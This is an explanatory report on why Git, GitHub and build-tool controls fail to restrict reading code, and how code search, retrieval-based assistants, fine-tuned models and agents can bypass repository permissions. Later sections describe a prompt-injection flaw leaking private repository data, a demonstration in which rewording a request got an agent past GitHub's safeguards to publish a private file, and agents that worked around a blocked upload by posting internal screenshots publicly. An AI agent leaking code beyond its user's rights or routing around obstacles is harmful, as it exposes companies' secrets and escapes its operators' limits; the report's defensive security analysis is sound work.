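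Git's developers disagree about whether submodules are worth using. Schindelin advised Coiner against them after a bad experience in an earlier project. Beller thought people should improve submodules and that they could eventually let engineers search for a bug across repositories. Coiner was not considering submodules anyway, because VFS for Git did not support them.

### Filtered views with Josh

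Josh is a program that sits between engineers and a Git server and presents part of a monorepo as a separate repository. An engineer who clones the view for `website` gets only the files in that directory and the commits that affected them. When the engineer pushes changes, Josh adds them to the full repository. The program's manual, *Just One Single History*, explains that the view's history has no reference to the parts it leaves out. A view therefore hides even the names and IDs that a parent repository would show for its submodules.

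Newren recommended Josh to people who need a more flexible boundary than submodules allow, but Josh does not restrict who can read what by itself. The person who clones a view chooses the filter in the address, and Josh logs in to the main server with that person's account, which therefore needs access to the full repository. To use views as read limits, a company would have to block direct access to the main server and add its own check of which views each person may request.

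The company would also have to protect the files that define the views. Josh can store the list of directories in a view as an ordinary file inside the repository. When someone adds a directory to the list and pushes the change, Josh supplies that directory's contents. Anyone who can change the list can therefore read more code, so the company should require approval for changes from someone outside the team. Commit messages could also reveal secret code. If one commit changes both `website` and a secret directory, the message shown with `website` could mention the secret change unless the company sets a rule for Josh to rewrite it.

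Josh makes it easier to keep code on both sides of a boundary synchronized. Rust previously used another Git tool, subtree, which copies a project's files and history into the parent. For one project, Miri, subtree became so slow that a synchronization would not finish after many hours. Beránek and Jung found Josh about ten times faster, but Josh created a huge number of merge commits, which its developers were working to reduce. Rust's main repository contains everything, and the smaller ones contain parts of it. The same layout would suit a company that wants to show one directory to a contractor, because only people inside the company would be able to read everything.

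Someone who removes a directory from a view's list has to delete its files from the view separately. Otherwise the files stay there as a second copy that no longer receives updates, and any secrets in them remain readable by everyone who can use the view.

### Keeping or adopting a server with path rules

Path rules need the fewest changes to how engineers organize their code, but they require a system designed for them, such as Subversion or Perforce. Both are available to any company, but one that already uses Git would have to move its history and tools, and might lose features its engineers rely on. AMD wanted to move to Git even though it already had the read limits it needed.

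Nienhuys warned that in a monorepo a company also has to enforce the same read permissions in its code browser, search engine and automated test output. Each of these may hold a copy of a restricted file under separate access rules.

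## Controls that are mistaken for read restrictions

A company that keeps its code in one Git repository can't hide a directory from people who may clone the rest. Git, GitHub and common build tools have settings with names such as "owner", "protected" and "private" that sound like read restrictions but control other things.

Suppose the company in the first section's example keeps its four directories in a single GitHub repository and wants to stop Ben from reading `recipes`, which only Chloe needs. Ben can still read every recipe even if the company names Chloe as the directory's owner, protects the main branch, marks the recipes as private in the build system and sets up Ben's laptop so that `recipes` doesn't appear among his files.

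### Code owners

CODEOWNERS is a text file in the repository that matches paths to the people responsible for them. The company's file has two lines:

```
/recipes/  @chloe
/.github/  @chloe
```

GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) describes a feature that "automatically requests reviews from the code owners" when someone proposes a change to their files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the change needs an owner's approval only if an administrator requires it, and one owner's approval is then enough.

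The second line covers the directory that holds the CODEOWNERS file. Without that line, someone could remove Chloe from the file without her approval and then change the recipes. A typo can also leave a directory without an owner, because GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax.

None of this affects who can read the file. GitHub shows a file's owner to anyone who opens the file and hovers over an icon, so Ben could see that Chloe owns `run7.cfg` while reading it.

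### Rules about writing

Branch protection also restricts changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* says the rules "define whether collaborators can delete or force push to the branch" (a force push overwrites its history) and set conditions for other pushes, such as passing tests. Administrators are exempt by default. The strictest setting locks the branch, which makes it read-only. Ben couldn't change a recipe on a locked branch, but he could still read it.

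GitHub's push rules look more like Subversion's path rules, since an administrator can write one for everything under `recipes`. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, such a rule rejects any push that changes a matching file, unless the sender is exempt. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (August 2026) announced finer control, such as blocking a type of file everywhere except at certain paths, but the rules still restrict only pushes. Anyone who can read the repository can also read its rulesets, so Ben could tell from a rule on `recipes` that the company considers the directory sensitive.

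Mercurial, the system from which Meta developed Sapling, comes with a control whose name is especially misleading. Its `acl` hook takes its name from access control lists, which do restrict reading in Piper. A hook is a program that runs at a set moment, in this case when changes reach the repository. The following rule denies everyone except Chloe, because the exclamation mark inverts the match:

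```
[acl.deny]
recipes/** = !chloe
```

The stated purpose of the hook in *acl.py* (Gelfer, 2006) is to "allow or deny write access to given branches and paths". One of its settings mentions "pull", which usually means fetching other people's work, but here it refers to changes that the protected repository pulls in from elsewhere. The server's hook doesn't run when Ben pulls from the server.

Mercurial's *ACL Extension*, a wiki page last edited in 2015, warns users not to mistake the extension's hook for a read restriction. The hook looks very similar to Subversion's path permissions, but Mercurial can't leave some of the changes out of what it sends. Instead, the page suggests subrepositories, Mercurial's counterpart to Git's submodules.

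### Build visibility

Bazel is the public version of part of Google's internal build system. Engineers describe each program, library or group of files as a "target" in a BUILD file. Chloe's looks like this:

```
# recipes/BUILD
filegroup(
    name = "run7",
    srcs = ["run7.cfg"],
    visibility = ["//visibility:private"],
)
```

Bazel's *Visibility* defines target visibility as control over "who may depend on your target", where "who" refers to packages, which are directories of code with their own BUILD files. A visibility list can't name people, so it can't allow one employee to read a file and prevent another from reading it.

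Suppose Ben changes `trainer` to depend on `//recipes:run7`, then builds it on a server that has the whole repository. Bazel stops with an error because the target is private. Ben can turn off the check for his own build with `--check_visibility=false`, an option intended for prototypes. He can also open `run7.cfg` and paste the settings into a file in `trainer`. The build will then succeed, because `trainer` no longer depends on anything in `recipes`.

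Bazel's documentation is easy to misread because it describes public visibility as granting "access" and says that visibility "protects source code". A newer feature, transitive visibility, also restricts indirect dependencies. Its stated purpose is to avoid "inadvertently leaking" a target to the rest of the build, where a leak means an unwanted dependency. According to VirtusLab's *Visibility*, Bazel 9.3.3 and a release candidate for version 10 enforce the feature only if the engineer passes an experimental flag.

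Transitive visibility could still protect a secret in one situation. If `website` used a library that in turn used `recipes`, the rule would stop the build, which might otherwise send the company's training settings to customers' browsers.

Meta's tools use the word "visibility" in the same way. Buck is the predecessor of Meta's current build tool, and its documentation, *Visibility*, gives the purpose as stopping developers from "reaching across" a large project and pulling in more code.

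Google had the same purpose when it made new APIs private by default in 2011. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* explains that adding a dependency was so easy that teams often didn't think about the consequences. Unnecessary dependencies made programs larger, added building and testing work, and left projects exposed to breakages in other teams' code. Google had tools for finding and removing these dependencies, but it wanted code owners to be able to prevent them. Potvin and Levenberg recommend that other companies introduce such a mechanism as early as possible. Five years after the change, Google's engineers could still read nearly all of the code.

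### Smaller copies of the repository

Three other tools limit how much code an engineer's computer holds. They come closest to hiding a directory, because `recipes` may be missing from the files on Ben's computer.

The first is sparse checkout, which Git's documentation describes as changing the working tree, the folder of files an engineer works in, "from having all tracked files present to only having a subset". But an ordinary clone copies the whole repository and its history to Ben's laptop in compressed form. Sparse checkout only stops Git from unpacking `recipes` into his folder, so he can still read the recipes, even without a network connection.

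The second, partial clone, leaves file contents on the server until the engineer needs them. Git calls it "a performance optimization", meant for repositories so large that a full clone could take hours or days. Suppose the company combines the two. Ben clones with the options `--filter=blob:none` and `--sparse`, then runs `git sparse-checkout set trainer`. His laptop now has the names of the files in `recipes` but not their contents. He can get the contents with any of these commands:

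```
git show main:recipes/run7.cfg      # print the current recipe
git show main~10:recipes/run7.cfg   # print it as of ten commits ago
git grep learning_rate main         # search every directory
git sparse-checkout add recipes     # add the directory to his folder
```

When Ben runs the first command, Git looks up the ID of `run7.cfg` in the directory listing, finds that the contents are missing and requests them from the server. The server confirms that Ben may read the repository and sends the file. Chloe's ownership, the branch rules and the private build target don't affect whether he can read it. Ben could also open the file on GitHub's website.

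Git's developers intentionally made commands that search or display the history ignore the limits of a sparse checkout by default. Git's design document *sparse-checkout* explains that many people who work on one part of a repository still want to look things up in the rest of it. The developers may change this default, but they also plan an option to search everything. Commands that export code, such as `git archive`, always ignore the limits.

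Ben could receive a recipe without asking for it. If he merges two branches with conflicting changes to `run7.cfg`, Git writes the file into his folder so that he can resolve the conflict. If he wanted everything, he could run `git sparse-checkout disable` to restore all the current files, then `git backfill` to download the older versions.

A virtual file system makes reading easier still, because the directory appears in Ben's folder and he can open the file. Meta says it built EdenFS for speed, because writing every file to disk can take a long time in a repository as large as its own. Unless the server checks permissions, as Piper does with its access lists, a virtual file system delivers any file the engineer opens.

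### How the confusion spreads

GitHub's own advice to customers blurs the difference between approving code changes and reading code. In *Exploring repository architecture strategy*, a guide comparing monorepos with multiple repositories, Hiller (2024) recommends controlling access in a monorepo by assigning roles and using CODEOWNERS "to manage permissions and code reviews efficiently". The guide's checklist also suggests CODEOWNERS for defining permissions.

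This is correct if "permissions" means the power to approve changes. But for multiple repositories, the same part of the guide recommends repository-specific permissions "to control access and maintain security". A reader who compares the two could reasonably conclude that CODEOWNERS restricts access to a directory just as those permissions restrict access to a repository. A company that acted on this would let everyone with access to the monorepo read its recipes. Hiller warns that managing access for a large team can be difficult in a monorepo, but does not mention that GitHub cannot restrict read access to a single directory.

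On GitLab's forum, a user named Ahmad asked whether it was possible to restrict access to one folder. The answer was that anyone who can view a repository can view all its folders. Another user later suggested a submodule, which works because it is a separate repository.

Another Git feature, namespaces, makes one repository look like several, each with its own branches. Git's documentation warns that namespaces are "not effective for read access control". The apparent repositories share one store of objects, so someone who knows the ID of a hidden object can create a reference to it in a namespace they are allowed to use. The server already has the object, so it doesn't require them to send a copy. When they next fetch from that namespace, the server sends them the object.

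A company can avoid these mistakes by logging in with an ordinary engineer's account and trying to print both the current version and an old version of a secret file.

### What these controls do for security

With all these controls on, Ben's exposure is still 550 files, the same as when everything was open. The controls would not have stopped Levandowski or Ding either, because both men copied files and did not need to change any.

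The main security benefit of required approvals is that they protect the integrity of the code. If an intruder takes over Ben's account, the intruder still needs Chloe's approval to change the recipes. The same requirement would make it harder to tamper with a data filter. It also leaves a record of who proposed each change and who approved it.

Partial clones and virtual file systems let a company log what engineers fetch, so it could notice one of them reading training recipes. With Git, someone must first match the object IDs in each request to files. These tools also limit what a thief gets from a stolen laptop, provided the company cuts off the laptop's access to the server. Sparse checkout after an ordinary clone has neither benefit.

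Build visibility can make real segmentation easier later. If few other directories depend on `recipes`, the company can move it to a separate repository without breaking much. The visibility lists show which directories may use it and CODEOWNERS shows who is responsible for it, so the company can use both to start a list of permitted readers.

The table shows how each control affects the four powers over a file in `recipes`.

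| Control | Read | Change | Approve changes | Build with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODEOWNERS alone | No limit | No limit | Asks owners to review | No limit |
| CODEOWNERS with required approval | No limit | Needs an owner's approval to enter a protected branch | At least one owner must approve | No limit |
| Branch protection | No limit | Limits pushes, merges and deletions | Can require a set number of approvals | No limit |
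| GitHub push rules | No limit | Block pushes that change chosen paths | No limit | No limit |
| Mercurial's `acl` hook | No limit | Blocks changes to chosen branches or paths | No limit | No limit |
| Bazel or Buck visibility | No limit | No limit | No limit | Limits which targets may depend on it |
| Sparse checkout | No limit, but the file is not in the engineer's folder at first | No limit | No limit | Engineer must first add the file to the folder |
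| Partial clone | No limit, but the contents stay on the server until needed | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Virtual file system | No limit, but the contents stay on the server until needed | No limit | No limit | No limit |

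## Code search and AI coding assistants as ways around permissions

Suppose the company from the first section moves each of its four directories into a separate Git repository and gives each engineer access only to the ones they need. Ben can no longer clone `recipes`. But the company runs a search engine for its code and an AI coding assistant. If either uses a copy of the code with looser permissions, Ben can still read the recipes through it, and the repository's own log won't show that he did.

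### How a search engine gets its copy

Reading every file for each search would take too long. GitHub (2023) calculated that one such search through the 115 terabytes of code in its search engine would occupy 2,048 processor cores for 96 seconds. The engine therefore builds an index in advance, listing the files that contain each short string of characters. With three-character strings, a search for `recipe` looks up `rec`, `eci`, `cip` and `ipe` and keeps only the files on all four lists. The engine then checks the text of those files, because a file can contain all four strings without containing `recipe`.

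This last step requires the text itself as well as the lists. GitHub's index took up 25 terabytes, including a compressed copy of all the unique content.

A program called a crawler collects the text. Glean's *How code search works*, the documentation for a workplace search product, describes a crawler that reads every file in all connected repositories and then picks up changes. In the example, the crawler's account has an exposure of 550 files, although no engineer's exposure is now above 350. Some indexing accounts can also write to repositories. According to Sourcegraph's *Repository permissions*, the account in an older version of this commercial code search engine needed read and write access to all relevant repositories so that it could list the people with access to each.

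### Filtering the results

GitHub's engine restricts results by adding the user's permissions to each query. If Ben searches for `learning_rate`, the query looks roughly like this:

```
And(
  Regex("learning_rate"),
  Or(
    RepoIDs(trainer),
    PublicRepo()
  )
)
```

Ben types only the search term, and the engine adds the `Or` clause. A match in `recipes` fails that clause, so it never enters his results. The engine checks permissions again after combining and sorting the results.

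Unlike a Git server, GitHub's index also records every repository and path where each file appears, so the engine can check whether Ben may see a file.

The alternative is a separate index for each compartment, on a server that only its members can reach. A mistake in the filter then can't reveal the recipes to Ben, and an intruder who breaks into the main index doesn't get them either. But the company has to run more servers, and each of Chloe's searches has to query two indexes and merge the results. Separate indexes make sense for a few very sensitive repositories, but a company with hundreds of compartments would probably have to rely on filtering.

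Sourcebot, another code search tool, can filter results using permissions copied from the service that hosts the code, but only if the customer has the paid plan and configures the feature, according to Sourcebot's *Permission syncing*.

Perforce customers have more to configure. Sourcegraph converts Perforce's contents into Git repositories before indexing them, and it can't enforce Perforce's path rules unless an administrator enables permission syncing. Syncing alone handles permissions only for whole repositories. Rules for individual files require another setting, which Sourcegraph lists as experimental. The indexing account also needs Perforce's highest access level, "super", to read the rules.

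Even then, Sourcegraph by default ignores the network address in a Perforce rule. If a rule lets Chloe read `recipes` only from the office, she could still read it through the search engine from anywhere, and so could a thief with her password. An administrator can enforce the addresses with a third setting. File-level permissions also don't work with Batch Changes, Sourcegraph's tool for making the same change in many places.

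### Snippets, cross-references and stale permissions

A search result usually shows the matching line and a few lines around it. If a training setting fits on one line, showing that excerpt is as bad as showing the whole file. Even a count of hidden results can confirm a guess, because an employee who searches for a guessed setting can learn that one match exists in code they can't open.

Cross-references, which link a function's name to its definition and to the code that calls it, can also show text from a closed file. GitHub warns of a similar leak in its AI assistant, Copilot. Even if an administrator tells Copilot to ignore a file, the code editor may still pass Copilot information from it, such as the definition that appears when an engineer hovers over a name.

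Permissions in the copy can also be out of date. Sourcegraph's *Permission syncing* calculates the delay for a company with 5,000 users. Every 15 seconds, the software schedules a check of the ten users whose permissions were updated least recently, so a full round takes 125 minutes. If the company removed Ben from `trainer` just after his check, he could keep searching it for about two hours.

In Sourcegraph's second example, 10,000 users can each read 300 repositories. Sourcegraph estimates that a full round would take about 25 days because GitHub accepts only 5,000 requests an hour. The estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error. The example assumes each request returns up to 100 repositories, so the round would need 30,000 requests, not 3 million, and would take about six hours. Sourcegraph recommends reducing the delay with webhooks, which are messages GitHub sends when a permission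 changes.

A few hours' delay is a minor weakness compared with a filter that nobody turned on. Old copies that nobody deletes can cause more trouble. In February 2025 the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot was returning content from one of Lasso's private repositories. Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had kept a copy. According to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database, the problem affected thousands of repositories, including some of Microsoft's. The repositories that Lasso (2025) called private had all once been public, so the failure was in removing old copies, not in checking permissions inside a company.

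### Assistants that retrieve code

An AI model that was not trained on a company's code can still answer questions about it through retrieval. The company stores another copy of the code, divided into short passages, and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts the question into an embedding too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds those passages to the text that the model receives.

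As with search, permissions are preserved if the software removes every passage that Ben may not read before the model receives anything. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, note that this filtering can largely rely on existing access controls. The company has to check permissions on every question and keep the copied permissions up to date. Retrieval also lengthens the model's input, which makes each answer more expensive.

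The check has to come first because a model does not reliably withhold information it has received. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) describes a flaw that let attackers use this method to extract data from private repositories. A filter based on the user's permissions would not necessarily stop such an attack, because an assistant can leak code that its user is allowed to read.

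A company can keep its most sensitive files away from the assistant, which GitHub calls content exclusion. If the administrator of `recipes` excludes its files, Copilot ignores them for everyone who works in that repository, so Chloe loses Copilot's help with her own code. As of August, exclusion did not work in Copilot's agent mode in code editors, where the model carries out a task by itself, and it did not cover symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. In September, GitHub announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) that exclusion now covered the Copilot app and the command-line tool.

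### Models trained on internal code

A company can instead fine-tune a model, or train it further on the company's own code. What the model learns is spread across its weights, so the company can't apply an access list to just the part learned from `recipes`. Tiwari and colleagues note that training on every repository may let employees learn about code they aren't allowed to read, while training only on code that everyone can read would make the model less useful.

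*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) measured how much code such models memorize. The researchers fine-tuned six models on 25 Python repositories that were newer than the models. They took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from the training code, gave each model the first half of each passage and checked whether it produced the second half exactly or nearly. The models memorized some passages of every type. They were most likely to memorize passages that were simple or appeared often, such as license notices, and larger models memorized more. A training setting that appears in one file is therefore at less risk than a rule that engineers copy into every configuration file. However, the test counts only close copies, and a model could explain a secret method without reproducing its code.

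Catal and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which limits each passage's influence on training and adds random noise. Even a small amount of noise cut the memorization of licenses by about 70%, and the models wrote working code about as well as before. But it cut the memorization of control flow, the code that decides what a program does next, by only about 20%. This is a serious limitation because control flow is more likely than a license to contain something secret. The method also protected only single passages. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the protection weakens when many related passages must stay secret together, as they would in a closed repository, and that it limits what authorized users can get from the code.

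Tiwari and colleagues propose a stricter test. Let *D* be the training code, divided into repositories, and let *a* be the set of repositories that a user may read. For every question *x*, the model *M* must satisfy

*M*<sub>D</sub>(*a*, *x*) = *M*<sub>D′</sub>(*a*, *x*)

for any other training code *D′* that is identical in all the repositories in *a*. In the example, the company could replace every file in `recipes` with a blank page before training, and Ben's answers would have exactly the same probabilities as before.

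The most direct way to pass the test is to train a separate model for each set of repositories that someone may read. With *m* repositories there are up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> such sets, and Tiwari and colleagues consider training that many models impractical unless *m* is very small. A company needs models only for the sets its employees actually have. The example company needs three models, one per engineer, but a company with thousands of employees in overlapping teams could need hundreds.

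The paper's own design trains one small add-on, called an expert, for each repository. When a user asks a question, the software picks the most relevant experts from those the user may access and combines their outputs. It can't use code the user can't access even to choose the experts, because the choice could reveal something about that code. In tests on public code, the design improved the model's predictions by 44% to 62% over a model trained only on public data, and added at most 1.9% to the response time when the experts ran in parallel. The tests used GPT-2 and OPT, which are small and outdated by current standards, so they show that the design can work but not how well it would work for a frontier model.

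More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models have no built-in way to enforce detailed permissions. *Permit* (2026) points out that separate add-ons require more resources as roles and permission levels multiply. Both propose adjusting the model's internal calculations for each user. The secrets would remain in the weights, so protecting them would depend on the adjustment working every time.

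For an AI developer, the safest choice is probably to leave closed repositories out of the training data and let the assistant retrieve code from them only for people allowed to read them. However, *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval for code completion on two large proprietary repositories and found that fine-tuning worked better, even when both used the same information.

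### The internal models at Google and Meta

Both companies have trained models on their internal code and given them to engineers across the company.

Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe Google's model, Gemini for Google, in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*. Its training data is about a trillion tokens and includes code, reviews, design documents, production logs, and records of engineers' searches and the documentation they opened. In a blind test with 29,000 developers, those using the customized model needed 23% fewer attempts per request on average than those using ordinary Gemini, and more of its code survived later editing. Kini and colleagues mention strict rules on the use of internal code, but only to explain why they didn't test models from outside Google.

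Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2023) describe Meta's coding assistant, CodeCompose, in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*. They fine-tuned a small public model on a few billion lines of Meta's code and made it available to all of the company's engineers. When they hid lines in files the fine-tuned model had not seen, it reproduced the hidden line exactly 40% to 58% of the time, depending on the programming language, which was 1.4 to 4.1 times as often as the public model. They chose training files by how recently the code had been changed and whether it was still in use, and they list no filter for who was allowed to read it.

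Neither company appears to have explained publicly how its model treats restricted directories. Google may have left out its restricted files or given the model access to all of them. If nearly everyone can read nearly everything, a single model for all engineers reveals little that they couldn't already look up, and the company needs none of the designs above. Defenders of open code did not have this advantage in mind in 2016.

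### Conversation logs

When Chloe asks an assistant why a training run failed, the conversation may contain her recipe, the results of earlier runs and the assistant's explanation of both. If the company stores that conversation where the assistant's developers can read it, they can see the recipe even if they don't have access to its repository.

Companies have good reasons to keep records of their engineers' activity, such as training AI models. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes training data drawn from logs of engineers' edits, builds, reviews and the code they copied and pasted. These records can easily reach the wrong people, as Meta's records of employees' activity did in June 2026.

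To preserve permissions, a company can restrict each conversation to people who are allowed to read every file used in it, and delete the conversation after a short time. The assistant's developers then lose the records of its hardest cases, and Ben may be unable to open a conversation that Chloe wants to share with him. The company also has to leave those conversations out of the training data for any model that Ben can use.

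### Agents and the accounts they use

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by opening files, running tests and proposing a change. It needs an account to do this, and companies often give programs a service account, which belongs to the program rather than a person. If the agent's service account can read all four repositories, Ben can ask the agent about `recipes`, and the server will accept the request because the agent's account has access. This makes the agent a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

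Levi demonstrated this problem in *GitLost*, for the security company Noma Security, in July 2026. GitHub had begun to offer agents that respond to events in a repository, such as a new bug report. The agent in the demonstration could read an organization's private repositories and post public comments. Someone with no account in the organization submitted a request that looked harmless, and the agent published a file from a private repository. GitHub had safeguards against this, but rewording the request got past them. The researchers used their own repositories, but an organization with the same settings would have been open to the same attack.

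A safer agent acts with the rights of the person who gave it the task, so Ben's agent can read only what Ben can. Microsoft Tech Community advises companies to assume that Copilot's agents may be able to read any file the developer can. This restriction stops Ben from reading `recipes` through his agent, but code from `recipes` could still leak outside through Chloe's. It also makes some jobs harder. An agent scheduled to run overnight has no user whose rights it can use, and a change that affects repositories with different readers may need several agents or a person with access to all of them.

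Agents have also exposed material without any attacker. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported over 13,000 internal images that developers at more than 300 organizations, including a frontier AI laboratory, had published on GitHub. Developers had asked agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts images for a code review only through a web browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them put the screenshots in public repositories instead. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, adds that 93% of the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where the companies' security teams were unlikely to look. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

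Limits on reading would not have prevented this, because the agents needed to see the screens they were testing. The images were screenshots, not source code, so they probably revealed less about how the products worked. The case is still worrying for an AI developer that relies on closed repositories, because it shows that an agent may work around a technical obstacle. An agent that can't open a file might look for the same text in a search index or an old log.

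### When agents write most of the code

AI already writes or drafts over 75% of Google's code, according to a figure that Kini and colleagues cite. At a company like this, programs also do most of the reading needed to write code, and the company can set much narrower limits for a program than for a person. Chloe's job requires 350 files over a year. If she asks an agent to fix one crash, the agent might need only 20 of them, and the company could grant it access to those 20 and withdraw that access when it finishes. Someone who took control of that agent would get 20 files instead of 350.

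It is hard to know in advance which 20 files the agent will need, because programmers usually find out as they go, by following a function from one file to the next. Kini and colleagues used finished code changes to reconstruct the searches a developer would plausibly have run and the files they would have looked through. A company could use similar records to estimate which files each kind of task requires, and let the agent request any others. If people have to approve every request, they will slow the agents down and may start approving without looking.

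The agent's output also needs a rule. The strictest rule lets someone read what the agent writes only if they may read every file it opened. Under this rule, if Chloe's agent opens `recipes` to fix a crash in `trainer`, Ben can't see the fix until Chloe has checked that it reveals nothing from `recipes`. With many agents in use, these checks could take up much of the time the agents save.

Some agents need broad access to do their job. Google, for instance, uses its customized model for large migrations across many projects. In the example, such an agent would have an exposure of 550 files. It is in one respect a greater risk than an engineer with the same access, because an attacker may be able to direct it just by adding text to something it reads. A company may also run hundreds of copies with the same weakness.

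The company can reduce this risk by not letting any agent both read code widely and send anything outside the company. A migration agent could run on machines without internet access. It could submit its changes to each directory's owners for review, as Google's Rosie tool did long before Google had AI agents. The company could block agents that deal with customers or post in public repositories from reading any closed code.

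## What has been measured about open code and developer productivity

Engineers who can't read a file may have to wait for a colleague to explain it, or may duplicate existing code. The fourth premise of the case for segmentation is that these delays and repeated work do less harm than read limits prevent. Most published measurements of how engineers use open code come from Google. They show how much engineers read outside their own area and how highly they value it. But nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to close code to some engineers and compare their output with that of colleagues who can still read it.

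### Searching and editing at Google

Jaspan and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,902 from about 23,000 software engineers at Google. All had worked there for at least three months, had committed code in the previous six months, and averaged at least five hours a week in the company's developer tools. Of those sampled, 869 (46%) completed the survey. They rated how much being able to search almost all of Google's source code, and being able to edit code from almost any project, mattered to their velocity (roughly, how fast they get work done) and to the quality of their code.

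| Rating | Searching, for velocity | Editing, for velocity | Searching, for quality | Editing, for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 79% | 17% | 67% | 12% |
| Very important | 17% | 26% | 22% | 17% |
| Moderately important | 3% | 33% | 8% | 30% |
| Slightly important | 1% | 19% | 2% | 25% |
| Not at all important | 0% | 5% | 0% | 16% |

These answers weaken the case for segmentation. Many engineers could fairly easily give up editing other teams' code, but need-to-know rules would remove some of the read access they say they depend on.

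However, the answers don't show which files engineers need. Respondents were rating access to the code that Google had left open, so an engineer could call search extremely important without ever needing the closed files.

### Reading outside the home product area

Jaspan and colleagues compared the answers with Google's logs for 2016. Google assigned each of about 28,000 engineers to one of 12 product areas, so an average area had more than 2,000. The researchers used project records to identify which area owned each directory or, where they couldn't, looked at who had reviewed changes to it. They calculated what share of each engineer's file views and commits fell outside their own area.

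| Engineers, ranked by share | File views outside the area | Commits outside the area | File views outside the area, without common files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Median | 28% | 5% | 18% |
| 90th percentile | 69% | 60% | 61% |

The median engineer therefore read other areas' code fairly often and seldom changed it, which fits the survey.

The last column leaves out the most widely used libraries, build files and descriptions of services' interfaces. Excluding them lowers the median by more than a third, though Jaspan and colleagues call the difference minor. The lower figure is the better guide to what developers would lose under segmentation, since a company that closed its code by product area would presumably leave its common libraries open.

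Even 18% probably understates how often engineers read other teams' code, because each area contained many teams. Giving every team its own compartment would block more reading than this, while closing only a few directories would block far less. The logs also cover only Google's web-based code browser, not files that engineers opened in an editor, and they can't show whether a file was useful to the person who opened it.

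Engineers also varied widely around the median. A tenth of them made more than 69% of their file views outside their own area. This group probably includes some of the specialists who refactor code across the company, and a uniform rule would disrupt their work most.

### Preferences for one repository or several

Of the 869 respondents, 379 had worked at a company with multiple repositories. Of those, 326 preferred Google's codebase, 22 preferred their most recent multi-repository codebase, and 31 had no preference.

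Google's internal tools were very popular, so some of these people may have been rating the tools. Jaspan and colleagues therefore also asked whether respondents would rather have Google's own codebase in one repository or in several smaller ones. This time 294 chose one, 26 chose several, and 52 had no preference. (The paper gives the shares who favored Google's approach as 88% and 79%. The counts give 86% for the first question, and 79% for the second only if we leave out seven people who seem not to have answered.)

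The second question was a reasonable attempt to hold the tools equal, but it didn't specify whether everyone could read the smaller repositories. Of the 234 people who explained their choice, 42 gave visibility as a reason for keeping one repository. They may have assumed that splitting the code would also restrict who could read it. More people mentioned velocity (59) or easier dependency management (45). The 294 votes are therefore only partly about read access, since they also reflect preferences about how code is stored.

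A comparison with open-source projects comes closer to separating the two, because anyone can read open-source code. Of the 337 respondents who had worked on such projects, 192 preferred Google's codebase, 33 preferred their open-source project's, and 40 preferred neither. Visibility was the benefit people mentioned most often when they compared Google with companies that used multiple repositories. In the open-source comparison it came second to developer tools, but 63 answers still mentioned it, which surprised the researchers. These respondents may have meant that one tool at Google could search everything. If so, some of the benefit they called visibility came from good search tools rather than permission to read.

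### What engineers liked about separate repositories

The survey also asked people with multi-repository experience what they had liked about it, and 227 answered. The most common benefit was stable dependencies, with 60 mentions. With separate repositories, a team can usually decide when to adopt a new version of a library, whereas at Google a library could change and break a project without warning. Faster builds were the next most common benefit, with 23 mentions, and the smaller size of the code had 17. In 50 answers, people reported little or no benefit.

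The engineers surveyed mentioned privacy ten times, which is too few to support the paper's abstract in listing access control among the significant benefits of separate repositories. But engineers are the wrong people to ask, because a read limit mainly benefits the company and engineers are likely to notice it only when it blocks their work. Security staff might have given very different answers.

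Respondents associated both single and separate repositories with faster work. A single repository made it easier to find code and examples, while separate repositories gave them less code to work with, faster builds and a free choice of tools. A company that splits its code might therefore recover some of the speed it loses by restricting who can read it. But it could split the code and still let everyone read all of it, so these gains shouldn't count in favor of read limits.

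### How far to trust the survey

Several features of the survey probably make open code look better than it is. People who dislike working in a huge shared codebase may avoid Google or leave it. The questionnaire asked about searching and editing before it asked respondents to describe benefits in their own words, which may have prompted them to mention visibility. Jaspan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They were also studying their own employer.

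The study's most serious limitation is that it doesn't measure output. It doesn't count completed projects, time spent or bugs, so we can't convert "extremely important" into a percentage of lost productivity. The survey is strong evidence that engineers at Google would object to losing company-wide search, and the logs show that they use their access. The survey is much weaker evidence of how much slower they would work without it.

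### Why developers search code

In an earlier study at Google, *How Developers Search for Code*, Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum looked more closely at what engineers were searching for. They followed 27 developers for two weeks. A browser extension showed each developer a short questionnaire when they opened the code search site, so they reported what they were about to do rather than recalling it later. The researchers combined the 394 responses with search logs.

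The developers averaged 12 queries per weekday, in about five sessions, though the median was six queries. In 37% of responses, they were searching code they did not know. If that share held for all sessions, the average developer searched unfamiliar code about twice a day.

Most of the other searches were in code that the developer had written (17%) or had seen before ("somewhat familiar", 44%). More than a quarter of queries were limited to one path, such as a project's directory. Need-to-know access would still allow many searches of familiar code, because people usually know the code they work on. It would affect others, because "somewhat familiar" included code that a developer had only looked at once.

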